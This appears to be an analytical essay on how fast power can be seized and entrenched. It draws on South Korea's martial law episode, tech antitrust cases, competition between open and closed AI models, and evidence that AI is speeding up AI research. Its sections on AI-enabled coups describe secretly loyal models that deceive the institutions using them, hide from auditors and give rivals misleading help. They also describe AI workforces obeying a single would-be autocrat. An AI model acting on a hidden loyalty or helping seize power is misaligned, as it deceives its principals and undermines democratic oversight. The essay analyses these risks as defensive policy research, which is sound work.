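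Some soldiers also did not want to succeed. GIGA describes officers who refused orders or deliberately stalled, though others complied. The political scientist Kang Won-taek, in OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), traces part of this reluctance to May 1980, when the military government killed many protesters in the city of Gwangju. The reluctance mattered most after the vote. For more than three hours, Yoon faced a binding demand but still had special forces in the capital, and the assembly could not have enforced its decision if the army had backed him.

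The margin was narrow, so the six hours are a poor measure of how strong the country's institutions were. Yoon and his allies had discussed martial law since at least March 2024. He had given important security posts to men from his old high school and reversed reforms meant to keep the security services out of politics. GIGA judges that a "less amateurish attempt" might have worked. If the troops had reached the assembly an hour earlier, it would still have had the legal power to cancel martial law, but too few members might have been inside to use it.

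### Two years of trials

The assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, which suspended his powers. Hundreds of security guards protected him in his residence until investigators managed to detain him on 15 January. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025, four months after his six-hour declaration.

The criminal cases have taken much longer. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for rebellion. The judge found that he had used soldiers and police in an illegal attempt to seize the assembly, arrest politicians and hold unchecked power for a "considerable" time, according to Michigan Public's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). Yoon has appealed. The rebellion case was one of eight criminal trials against him, according to Amnesty International's *South Korea* (2026).

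In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate sentence against Yoon for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest. ICTJ's *South Korea’s Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon* (2026) gives the term as seven years, but a later Associated Press report gives eight. On 26 November he won his first final acquittal, on a perjury charge, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

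On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut another of Yoon's sentences from 30 years to 23. That case concerns drones that he secretly ordered into North Korea well before he declared martial law. The court found that he had hoped to provoke a response that would justify the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

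The trials have also strained the institutions that stopped Yoon. On 19 November the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of his prime minister, Han Duck-soo, for aiding the declaration of martial law. The court ruled nine to three that prosecutors had not proved Han meant to help, and it sent the case back to a lower court. According to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*, the Democratic Party, which led the vote against martial law and now governs, accused the chief justice of "judicial insurrection". Some of its leaders threatened to impeach him.

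## How long companies take to become hard to dislodge

Companies usually take several years to reach a dominant position, longer than officers or presidents, because they have to win or buy their customers and can't order people to use their products. Courts are also slower with companies. Yoon's trials were still going on two years after his six hours of martial law, while the US government's case against Google over its search business, filed in October 2020, was still on appeal in December 2026.

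A company is entrenched when rivals can't take its customers even with a better or cheaper product, so a large market share alone isn't entrenchment.

### Network effects and tipping

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it, as a telephone does. Katz and Shapiro, in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), also counted indirect effects, such as the extra software that programmers write for a popular type of computer. In their model, buyers choose partly based on how big they expect each network to become, so expectations can decide which one wins. Officers choosing sides in a coup face a similar problem, but buyers have months or years to decide and can often use two products at once. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to resist making their products compatible with others, because compatibility would share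 the benefit of their size with smaller rivals.

Brian Arthur showed how chance can decide which technology wins such a market in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, customers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. In the example run below, customers value the technology they prefer at 10 and the other at 7.5, and each earlier user of a technology adds 1 to its value.

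| Customer | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B | 10.5 | 11 | B | 1 |
| 6 | A | 13 | 9.5 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A | 14 | 9.5 | A | 3 |
| 8 | B | 12.5 | 12 | A | 4 |

Customer 8 prefers B but chooses A, because A's lead of three users is worth more to them than the 2.5 they would gain from getting their preference. Every later customer will choose A too, so the market has tipped. If customers 6 and 7 had happened to prefer B, B would have been one user ahead and either technology could still have won.

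Before the market tips, the lead goes up or down by one with each customer, like a running count of heads minus tails. If the market tips at a lead of *N*, reaching that lead takes *N*² customers on average. That is 9 customers in this example, but 100 if the lead has to reach 10. Markets therefore tip fastest when network effects are strong compared with differences in taste. Markets for popular consumer products can tip within a few years.

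By the hundredth customer, A would have 98 users and B would have 2. To attract even someone who prefers it, B would then have to be worth more than 103.5 apart from its users, over ten times its original value. The example exaggerates the problem for most real products, because the thousandth user usually adds less value than the tenth. Economists also disagree about how often markets get stuck with an inferior product. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis examined the most famous supposed case, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better.

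Language models have weaker network effects than telephones or social networks, since a model doesn't give a user better answers just because their friends use it too. But a popular model attracts more compatible software and can give its developer more data to learn from.

### Switching costs, data and distribution

*Switching costs* are the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier. A company that replaces its accounting software has to convert its records, retrain its staff and check that nothing has broken. These costs begin when a customer adopts a product and grow as the customer connects more of its systems to it. Switching may take days for a simple service and can take years for a database that a whole company depends on.

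*Control of data* can be a further advantage if a product improves through use. Search engines improve by using data on which results people click, so the most popular one has the most data to improve with. The judge in the Google search case found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. An advantage like this takes years to build.

*Control of distribution* means being the product people encounter first. Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021, much of it to Apple, to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones, and about half of US searches went through defaults it had paid for. A default can take effect overnight. Each contract lasts only a few years, but a rich company can keep renewing them for decades.

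### How far the courts trailed the market

Microsoft's position in the 1990s rested on a network effect. Programmers wrote for Windows because most people used it, and people used it partly because of the programs. The Netscape browser threatened this by letting programmers write software that would run on any operating system. Microsoft released its own browser, Internet Explorer, in August 1995, bundled it with Windows and restricted what PC makers could do with Netscape's. Netscape's share of browser use fell from about 80% in early 1997 to about 50% by the summer of 1998. By the early 2000s, Internet Explorer had more than 90%.

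Google took longer. It was founded in 1998 and handled 80% of US searches by 2009. The government sued 11 years after that.

| Stage | Microsoft | Google search |
|---|---|---|
| Government sues | 18 May 1998 | 20 October 2020 |
| Trial begins | 19 October 1998 | 12 September 2023 |
| Judge rules that the company broke the law | 3 April 2000 | 5 August 2024 |
| Judge chooses a remedy | 7 June 2000: break-up | 2 September 2025: limits on contracts, and data sharing |
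| Appeals court rules | 28 June 2001: overturns the break-up but upholds the main finding | Not yet |
| Remedy becomes final | November 2002: settlement without a break-up | Not yet |
| Court oversight ends | May 2011 | Not yet |

The Microsoft case took four and a half years to produce a lasting remedy. That was fast by comparison, but too slow for Netscape, which agreed to sell itself to AOL in November 1998, a month after the trial began.

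In 2025, the judge in the Google search case refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but let it keep paying to be the default search engine. State enforcers want the appeals court to ban those payments, arguing that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google argues that it won by competing on merit and wants the court to throw out the monopoly ruling, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. The two sides have asked the court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They still disagree about how to carry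 out the judge's remedy.

According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, US agencies have tried three times in recent years to break up a large technology company and failed each time. The Federal Trade Commission is still trying to revive its case over Meta's deals to buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014.

### What displaced dominant companies

Dominant companies can lose their positions in less time than a lawsuit takes. News Corporation bought the social network MySpace for $580 million in 2005. Facebook had more US visitors by 2009, and News Corporation sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011. Network effects had made MySpace big but didn't keep its users, who could follow their friends to Facebook without closing their MySpace accounts. Nokia made about half of the world's smartphones when Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and it agreed to sell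 its phone business in 2013. Phones with large app stores had made Nokia's hardware strengths much less important. Internet Explorer lost its lead to Google's Chrome in 2012, a year after court oversight of Microsoft ended. Some people credit the antitrust case with making Microsoft too cautious to crush Google when it was young, which is plausible but hard to test.

IBM is the closest precedent for open AI models. The US government sued it in 1969 over its dominance of computing and dropped the case in 1982 without winning anything. IBM had launched its personal computer a few months earlier, with an operating system from Microsoft and a processor from Intel that other manufacturers could also buy. Compaq and others soon built cheaper machines that ran the same software, so customers could switch without giving anything up. IBM lost control of the market it had created, and lasting power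 went mostly to Microsoft and Intel, whose products every clone needed, rather than to the clone makers.

### Whether open models already restrain closed ones

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that open models cost 70–90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. One of the studies also found that open models' share of an online marketplace changed as their price and capability changed relative to closed models, which is consistent with the two competing for the same customers.

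Usage of open models has grown too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes software's requests to many different models, had open weights. Seven of the eight were Chinese. But OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch models, and its figures exclude everyone who uses a closed company's own app or buys directly from it. Mozilla, which favours open technology, also surveyed developers and found that half used both open and closed models, as one would expect if switching is easy. However, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, mainly because the tools for running them were worse.

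Closed companies have grown very quickly despite competition from open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion a year by August 2026. In their own tests, the open model Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the products built around it. Open models may still have kept closed firms' prices down, but nobody can observe what those firms would charge without that competition.

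Prices for open models can also rise. In August 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, raised its price for generating text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level. Mozilla describes this as the first increase in an open model's list price. But a developer that publishes its weights has limited power to raise prices, because other companies can host the same model and charge less, unless the licence stops them.

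Financial markets give weaker evidence. Björkegren studied 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, of which 23 were open. Yields on long-term US government bonds typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points in the weeks around a closed release and rose by about as much around an open one. Investors may therefore expect the two kinds of model to have different economic effects, for instance on who gets the profits. But the result is causal only if the release dates were unrelated to other news that moves yields. A fall in AI companies' share prices would be more direct evidence of competition. Björkegren found some signs of this around open releases, but the data were too noisy to be sure. The most famous market reaction came on 27 January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model helped reduce the chipmaker Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion, though the shares later recovered.

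The clearest evidence on switching comes from a November 2026 report by two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives. It found that American firms were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that it would need six months to replace one that was embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

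In a gloomier foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen also point out that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so a model that is free at first may become expensive.

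DoorDash's answers suggest that the comparison with Huawei is too pessimistic for most uses. Replacing a model doesn't involve removing equipment from mobile phone masts, and Airbnb can keep running the version it has even if Alibaba changes the terms for the next one. The chairmen's argument is stronger for models that are hard to trace, because a buyer who doesn't know which model is inside a product can't plan to replace it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned of this only because an independent developer identified it.

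### Chips, clouds, distribution and government contracts

Open models arrive quickly enough to compete with closed AI companies. Their release lag of about four months is much shorter than the five years Facebook took to overtake MySpace or the 11 years Google took to reach 80% of searches. The bigger problem is that a copy of the weights replaces only the model, and much of the industry's lasting power may lie elsewhere, as it did with the IBM PC.

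Running an open model at scale still takes advanced chips. Nvidia has spent almost two decades building the software that programmers use with its chips, and a rival needs years to design a competitive chip and persuade programmers to rewrite their code for it.

Most companies rent those chips from a few *cloud* providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The UK's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. These providers also finance the leading AI developers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) calls this arrangement circular, because Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which spends heavily on Amazon's chips and cloud services. Grogan also argues that open models have ended the advantage of companies that spend heavily on training large models. Anthropic's revenue growth since he wrote in March suggests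 that this claim was at least premature, but his account of the financing doesn't depend on it. Even if open models ruined the closed developers, the cloud companies could earn money by hosting the open ones.

The company that deals directly with customers controls *distribution*. Anysphere could change the model inside Cursor without most users noticing, and a company that controls a phone's operating system or an office software suite can put its own assistant in front of hundreds of millions of people.

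Government contracts change slowly because agencies have to approve suppliers and often run systems on closed networks, but they can end suddenly for political reasons. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from contracts, which Anthropic challenged in court in March. Grogan argues that governments will come to prefer open models because no supplier can withdraw them. According to IANS, Chinese military buyers have already asked for several open models, including models from four developers for a network cut off from the internet.

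### Whether safety rules would entrench the leading developers

Regulation can protect a dominant company for longer than a contract can. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may earn a few firms a lot of money while costing each customer only a little, so the firms have more reason to lobby than customers do. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new airline into the main long-distance market since its creation in 1938. Congress did not end that system until 1978. Such *regulatory capture* can take years to achieve and then last for decades.

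The dispute over whether this will happen in AI intensified on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed new laws for the most advanced developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases them on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower development at the frontier. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training as well as release. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, thinks the power to block training comes close to requiring a licence to train.

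David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories could absorb its fixed costs but the makers of many small, specialised models could not (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September he had said that product liability (lawsuits by people whom a product harms), rather than a system of official approval, should discipline AI companies.

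His argument has force. If compliance cost $50 million a year, for example, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a company earning $100 million. But small companies would have to pay only if the law covered them. Amodei's proposal is for frontier AI. He wants to strengthen California's 2025 law on frontier models, which places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar threshold would spare most of the small companies Sacks has in mind, but not a challenger that had grown large enough to threaten the leaders.

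Several of Amodei's proposals would be odd choices for a company that only wanted protection. They would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, and the waiting period would most hurt whoever was ahead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei would also leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and would not shield compliant companies from lawsuits. But a rule can entrench even companies that dislike it. An agency that decides which models are too capable would need expertise found mostly in the companies it regulates. Such rules could hurt open models most, even if nobody intended it, because a developer can't promise that safeguards will stay in place once anyone can remove them.

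Writers on both the right and the left distrust the companies' role in regulation. The conservative columnist Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because large companies are writing the rules themselves. In the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. So far there is little regulation to capture. VandeHei and Allen noted that Congress had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September.

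### When market power becomes political power

A company can dominate a market for decades and still have to obey the government. Microsoft and Google spent years defending themselves in court at the height of their success, and the government shut Anthropic out of federal contracts in the same month that investors valued it at $380 billion. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October 2026 lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the leaders of AI companies as a political liability. The treatment of Anthropic also shows that a government can put heavy pressure on an AI company, and a sitting leader could use that pressure to get the company's help with a power grab.

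A dominant company gains political power when officials can no longer risk acting against it. The extreme case is Britain's East India Company, which began as a trading firm in 1600. It became a government because it had its own army and, from 1765, the right to collect taxes in Bengal, not because of its share of trade. It ruled much of India until the British state took over in 1858. A modern company could gain a weaker form of the same power if it controlled what most voters see, or if the army and police could not operate without its systems.

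A company's power over a state that uses its model depends on how quickly the state can replace that model. A six-month replacement would be an inconvenience for DoorDash, but if a defence ministry needed that long to replace the model that runs its communications, the supplier could have decisive influence over a coup or self-coup lasting a few hours. A tested open model already running on the ministry's own computers would remove much of that influence, but one that the ministry still needed six months to download and adapt would not.

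## How AI could change the speed of a seizure

Officers who seize power need soldiers to follow them, and presidents who do so need officials to carry out their orders. When these people refuse, the seizure slows down and sometimes fails. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research institute Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people. They were most worried about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the projects that build the most capable AI, and they thought even established democracies would be at risk.

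### The level of AI the argument assumes

The argument assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, able to outperform the best human experts at skills that matter for seizing power, such as strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. Forethought estimated that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies, each working around the clock and doing a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. In 2025, many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

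The most extreme scenarios also need robots that can replace soldiers. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but robots still need major technical advances first, according to the report. A weaker AI system could save plotters work by drafting decrees or propaganda, but they would still need armed people.

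### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

An *AI workforce loyal to one leader* would carry out orders that human staff might refuse. Forethought expects strong pressure to make military and government AI obey the law instead, but describes several ways this could fail. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to demand obedience. Developers might train a system to follow both the law and the commander without deciding which comes first when they conflict. In a war, an army might deploy the system before testing it properly.

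An AI system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve the institution that uses it but actually works for someone else. The most likely culprit is the head of an AI company, who could order the company's AI systems to build the loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then pass it on to the next until a version reached the armed forces. In 2025, secret loyalties were crude, easy to discover and took a lot of work to create. Detection is expected to improve along with the deception, but an auditor could still miss a secret loyalty if its own AI were weaker than the company's, or if the company withheld the model's internals and training data.

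*Exclusive access* means that only a few people have the capabilities most useful for taking power. If everyone had them, Forethought says, "different actors could keep each other in check", which is also the political case for open models. Forethought expects access to narrow as training costs rise, as governments centralise AI projects, and as AI replaces the researchers who now need to use the best models. It also gives reasons why access might widen: the number of organisations near the frontier has grown, DeepSeek came close to the leaders with relatively little computing power, and thieves may steal a model's weights.

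Each of these dangers makes the others worse. A chief executive whose research is done by AI systems that obey every order needs no human accomplices to plant a secret loyalty in a model, and can use exclusive access to the best AI to hide it from outsiders. A president with exclusive access could get expert advice on putting obedient systems into the army. A secretly loyal model could also create exclusive access by working at full strength for its owner and giving everyone else poor or misleading help. An independent open model would be useful against this even if it were months behind, because a legislature would probably be better off with an older model it could trust than with a newer one secretly loyal to the plotters.

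### Which routes depend on an automated army

Forethought describes four routes to power that use military AI. It also considers how AI could assist an ordinary coup or a gradual takeover. The last column below is an inference from Forethought's descriptions.

| Route | What the plotters need first | Where most of the time would go |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI that obeys one leader | An army that already uses autonomous systems | Public procurement |
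| Military AI with a secret loyalty | The same, with systems built using a compromised model | Hidden work at the developer, then procurement |
| Hacking of military AI | The same, and a large lead in hacking | Procurement, then hidden preparation |
| Secret build-up of a new force | AI that can design weapons, and factories to make them | Hidden research and manufacturing |
| AI-assisted coup or gradual takeover | Some existing political or military power | The usual steps, some of them faster |

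A seizure of power would not require a fully automated army. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

### Fewer people to persuade

In Singh's theory, the outcome of a coup depends on what officers expect each other to do. Machines that follow orders don't try to guess which side will win, so plotters with enough of them would not have to convince other commanders that the coup had already succeeded. If the troops sent to South Korea's assembly had been machines that never stalled or refused, its members might not have had time to vote.

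Most coups are already over within days, so AI can't save much time at that stage. It could make a bigger difference afterwards, when new rulers often stay insecure for years, largely because other people with soldiers can remove them. If a ruler's army, police and officials were AI systems that obeyed only the ruler, rival officers would have no troops to lead and strikes would lose much of their force. The ruler could also replace the allies who had helped with the coup. Consolidation time (T) might then shrink from years to days, and an open model that trailed by a few months would arrive too late to help the ruler's opponents.

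AI would save less time in takeovers that rely on elections and courts. After his failed show of force in El Salvador's legislature, Bukele had to wait a year for an election. AI might have helped him win more votes or find another legal route, but it could not have brought the election forward.

### A longer preparation that nobody sees

Anyone who joins a plot could report it, so human plotters have a reason to recruit few people and move soon. Plotters who used AI systems instead could prepare for much longer. In a fictional example from Forethought, set in 2030, the head of a centralised US AI project replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He has it plant a secret loyalty in all later systems, which the armed forces buy and deploy. The first open move comes when combat robots surround the White House, and by then military leaders cannot stop them.

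The group's head start (S) in this story is very long, which can make the usable catch-up time, R = H + L + A − S, negative. In the earlier hypothetical case, the holding time (H), release lag (L) and adoption lag (A) added up to 12 months. If the group prepares for 18 months before its first open move, R is minus six months, so defenders will already have been using a comparable model for six months when the power grab begins.

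But that figure is for the model the group started with. If the group is inside an AI company and got a better model a month before it moved, defenders would need another 11 months to catch up. Defenders who don't know about the plot have no reason to use their AI against it. And having an equally good model would not give them control of the army's robots.

A long preparation gives auditors, legislators and rival companies more time to discover the plot. An open model could help them read procurement records or test a system before the army buys it. But they would probably need a closed model's weights and training data to search it thoroughly for a secret loyalty, and releasing a different model doesn't provide those.

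### How automated research could widen the gap

A four-month lag matters more if the best models improve a lot in that time. If AI takes over much of AI research, the leading developer could improve its models faster, and the better models could speed up its research again.

The table below shows where an open developer and a closed one stand after a year in three hypothetical cases. In each, the open developer starts four months behind. The capability gap is measured in months of progress at the original pace.

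| What happens to the pace of research | Capability gap | Wait for an open model to match the leader's current one |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer speeds up | 4 months | 4 months |
| The leader doubles its pace, and the open developer does the same four months later | 8 months | 4 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 16 months | 16 months |

In the middle case, the release lag is still four months, but the open model is twice as far behind in capability as in the first case. In the last case, the release lag quadruples to 16 months.

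Davidson estimated a 40% chance of a much larger, ninefold acceleration. In that scenario, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, measured at the recent pace, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A rival that automated its own research four months later would then be about three years behind by the same measure, a gap Forethought compares to the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

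### Evidence from Anthropic and Google

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. Staff of the evaluation group METR worked with the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If so, the models would have improved at only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, rather than the measured 1.9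 times.

The estimate of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the information the evaluators found most informative, because it could have helped other developers speed up. That reason is understandable for a company, but the redaction also keeps the information from developers of open models.

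Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration, because Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The unreleased models rule out that reading. Mowshowitz also cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude, Anthropic's model, leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and may have almost fully automated it by the end of that year.

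Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress is roughly twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. In a stock market filing in early November, the company said it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, outsiders learned of it almost four months later.

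Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found by contrast no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps to build its successors.

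Both statements could be true if AI is doing much of the work while further improvements become harder to find, leaving the overall pace almost unchanged. The situation may also have changed between the two statements. The October finding is better evidence than a remark in an interview because it came from a formal assessment. More frequent model releases also don't necessarily mean that the models are improving faster.

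Even the highest estimates for Anthropic are far below Davidson's ninefold pace. They are closer to the two doubling cases in the table, and which of those fits better depends on whether open developers also speed up. The pace could still increase. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that the evaluators found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

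### Where slow procurement would protect

Armies often take many years to put new technology into service. The US government chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter in October 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in July 2015. Forethought expects armies to be cautious with autonomous systems, and loyal AI can't take over an army that hasn't deployed it. A colonel plotting a coup in such an army would have the same old equipment and closed networks as the officers he wants to overthrow, and may get a new model no sooner than civilian organizations do. If every plot were like this, open models would have years to catch up.

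War can make armies re-equip much faster. Ukraine made more than a million small drones in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. People flew most of them, so a plotter using them would still have needed soldiers.

The argument about slow adoption is convincing for armies, police forces and large civil services. It is much weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model internally as soon as it works, and for a president's personal staff, since a dozen aides could start using a model the afternoon they get it to draft decrees or look for gaps in the constitution. The courts and legislatures that would have to respond to these small groups would take longer to adopt AI. A secret build-up of new forces would face an intermediate delay, because it avoids government procurement but still needs factories and materials.

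Slow procurement also gives no protection once the army has bought the systems. The army may buy them over many years for ordinary military reasons, with no coup planned. Someone who later plotted one would not have to wait for procurement, and might be able to change whom the systems obey with a software update. The safest time to prevent this is while the army is still buying. Forethought recommends using several independent suppliers and designing command systems so that no single person controls enough military AI to stage a coup. It also recommends sharing AI capabilities more widely.

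## How far open models trail the frontier

Recent measurements of the release lag (L) range from about two months to eight or more, mainly because researchers use different tests and counting rules. The basic method is to take an open model's score on a test and count the days from when a public closed model first scored at least that high to when the open model's weights came out.

### Lag at release and lag today

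Raschka calculated this lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. No open model had beaten Kimi by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed.

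Closed developers had this level of capability to themselves for 64 days, which is the lag at release. Anyone downloading the best open model on 3 December got one that was 93 days behind, which is the lag today. Lag today grows by one day every day and falls only when a better open model appears. If none appeared until 4 February 2027, Kimi's lag would reach 156 days and would have averaged 110 days over the three months after its release. When open models are released at regular intervals and with equal lags, the average lag today exceeds the lag at release by half the interval.

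The lag is longer for an institution that won't use Chinese models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 1 December.

Defenders cannot tell from either kind of lag how long they will wait for an open model as good as today's best closed one. Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the closed record to 368 by 3 December, and nobody can know its lag until an open model reaches that score. Past lags are only a guide, and they can mislead because they include only the waits that have ended. If every open developer stopped work tomorrow, past lags at release would stay the same, while lag today would keep growing.

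The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model was available through Moonshot's paid service from 23 October. Using that date gives a lag of 52 days, but a newspaper that needed a copy nobody could switch off still had to wait until Moonshot released the weights.

### What the main measurements found

Most general measurements combine many tests into one index. The Progress Index does this with *item response theory*, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. The method comes from research on school exams, and it estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, uses a simple version in which a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

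*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rescales the results so that every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In May 2026, the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

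Epoch AI has measured the lag twice on its own general index, using different methods. In October 2025, it took the levels of capability that open models had reached since January 2023 and found that they reached them an average of 3.5 months after closed models, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, it instead took each day of the year so far, found the best open model available, and counted back to the last day when the best closed model was not clearly better. The average was four months. The newer figure averages the lag across days, so it includes the waits between open releases, while the older one is closer to the lag at release. The rise from 3.5 months to four is therefore weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

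Both figures also count a near-tie as catching up. For the 2026 figure, Epoch recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat the older closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months, so four months is a generous estimate for open models. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

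Two other measurements cover only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the release dates of recent open models with those of closed models that performed about as well, and found a lag of four to seven months. In October, Epoch put the lag on its cyber index at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

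| Measurement | Index or tests | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | Average across levels of capability, near-ties count | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Average across days, near-ties count | 4 months |
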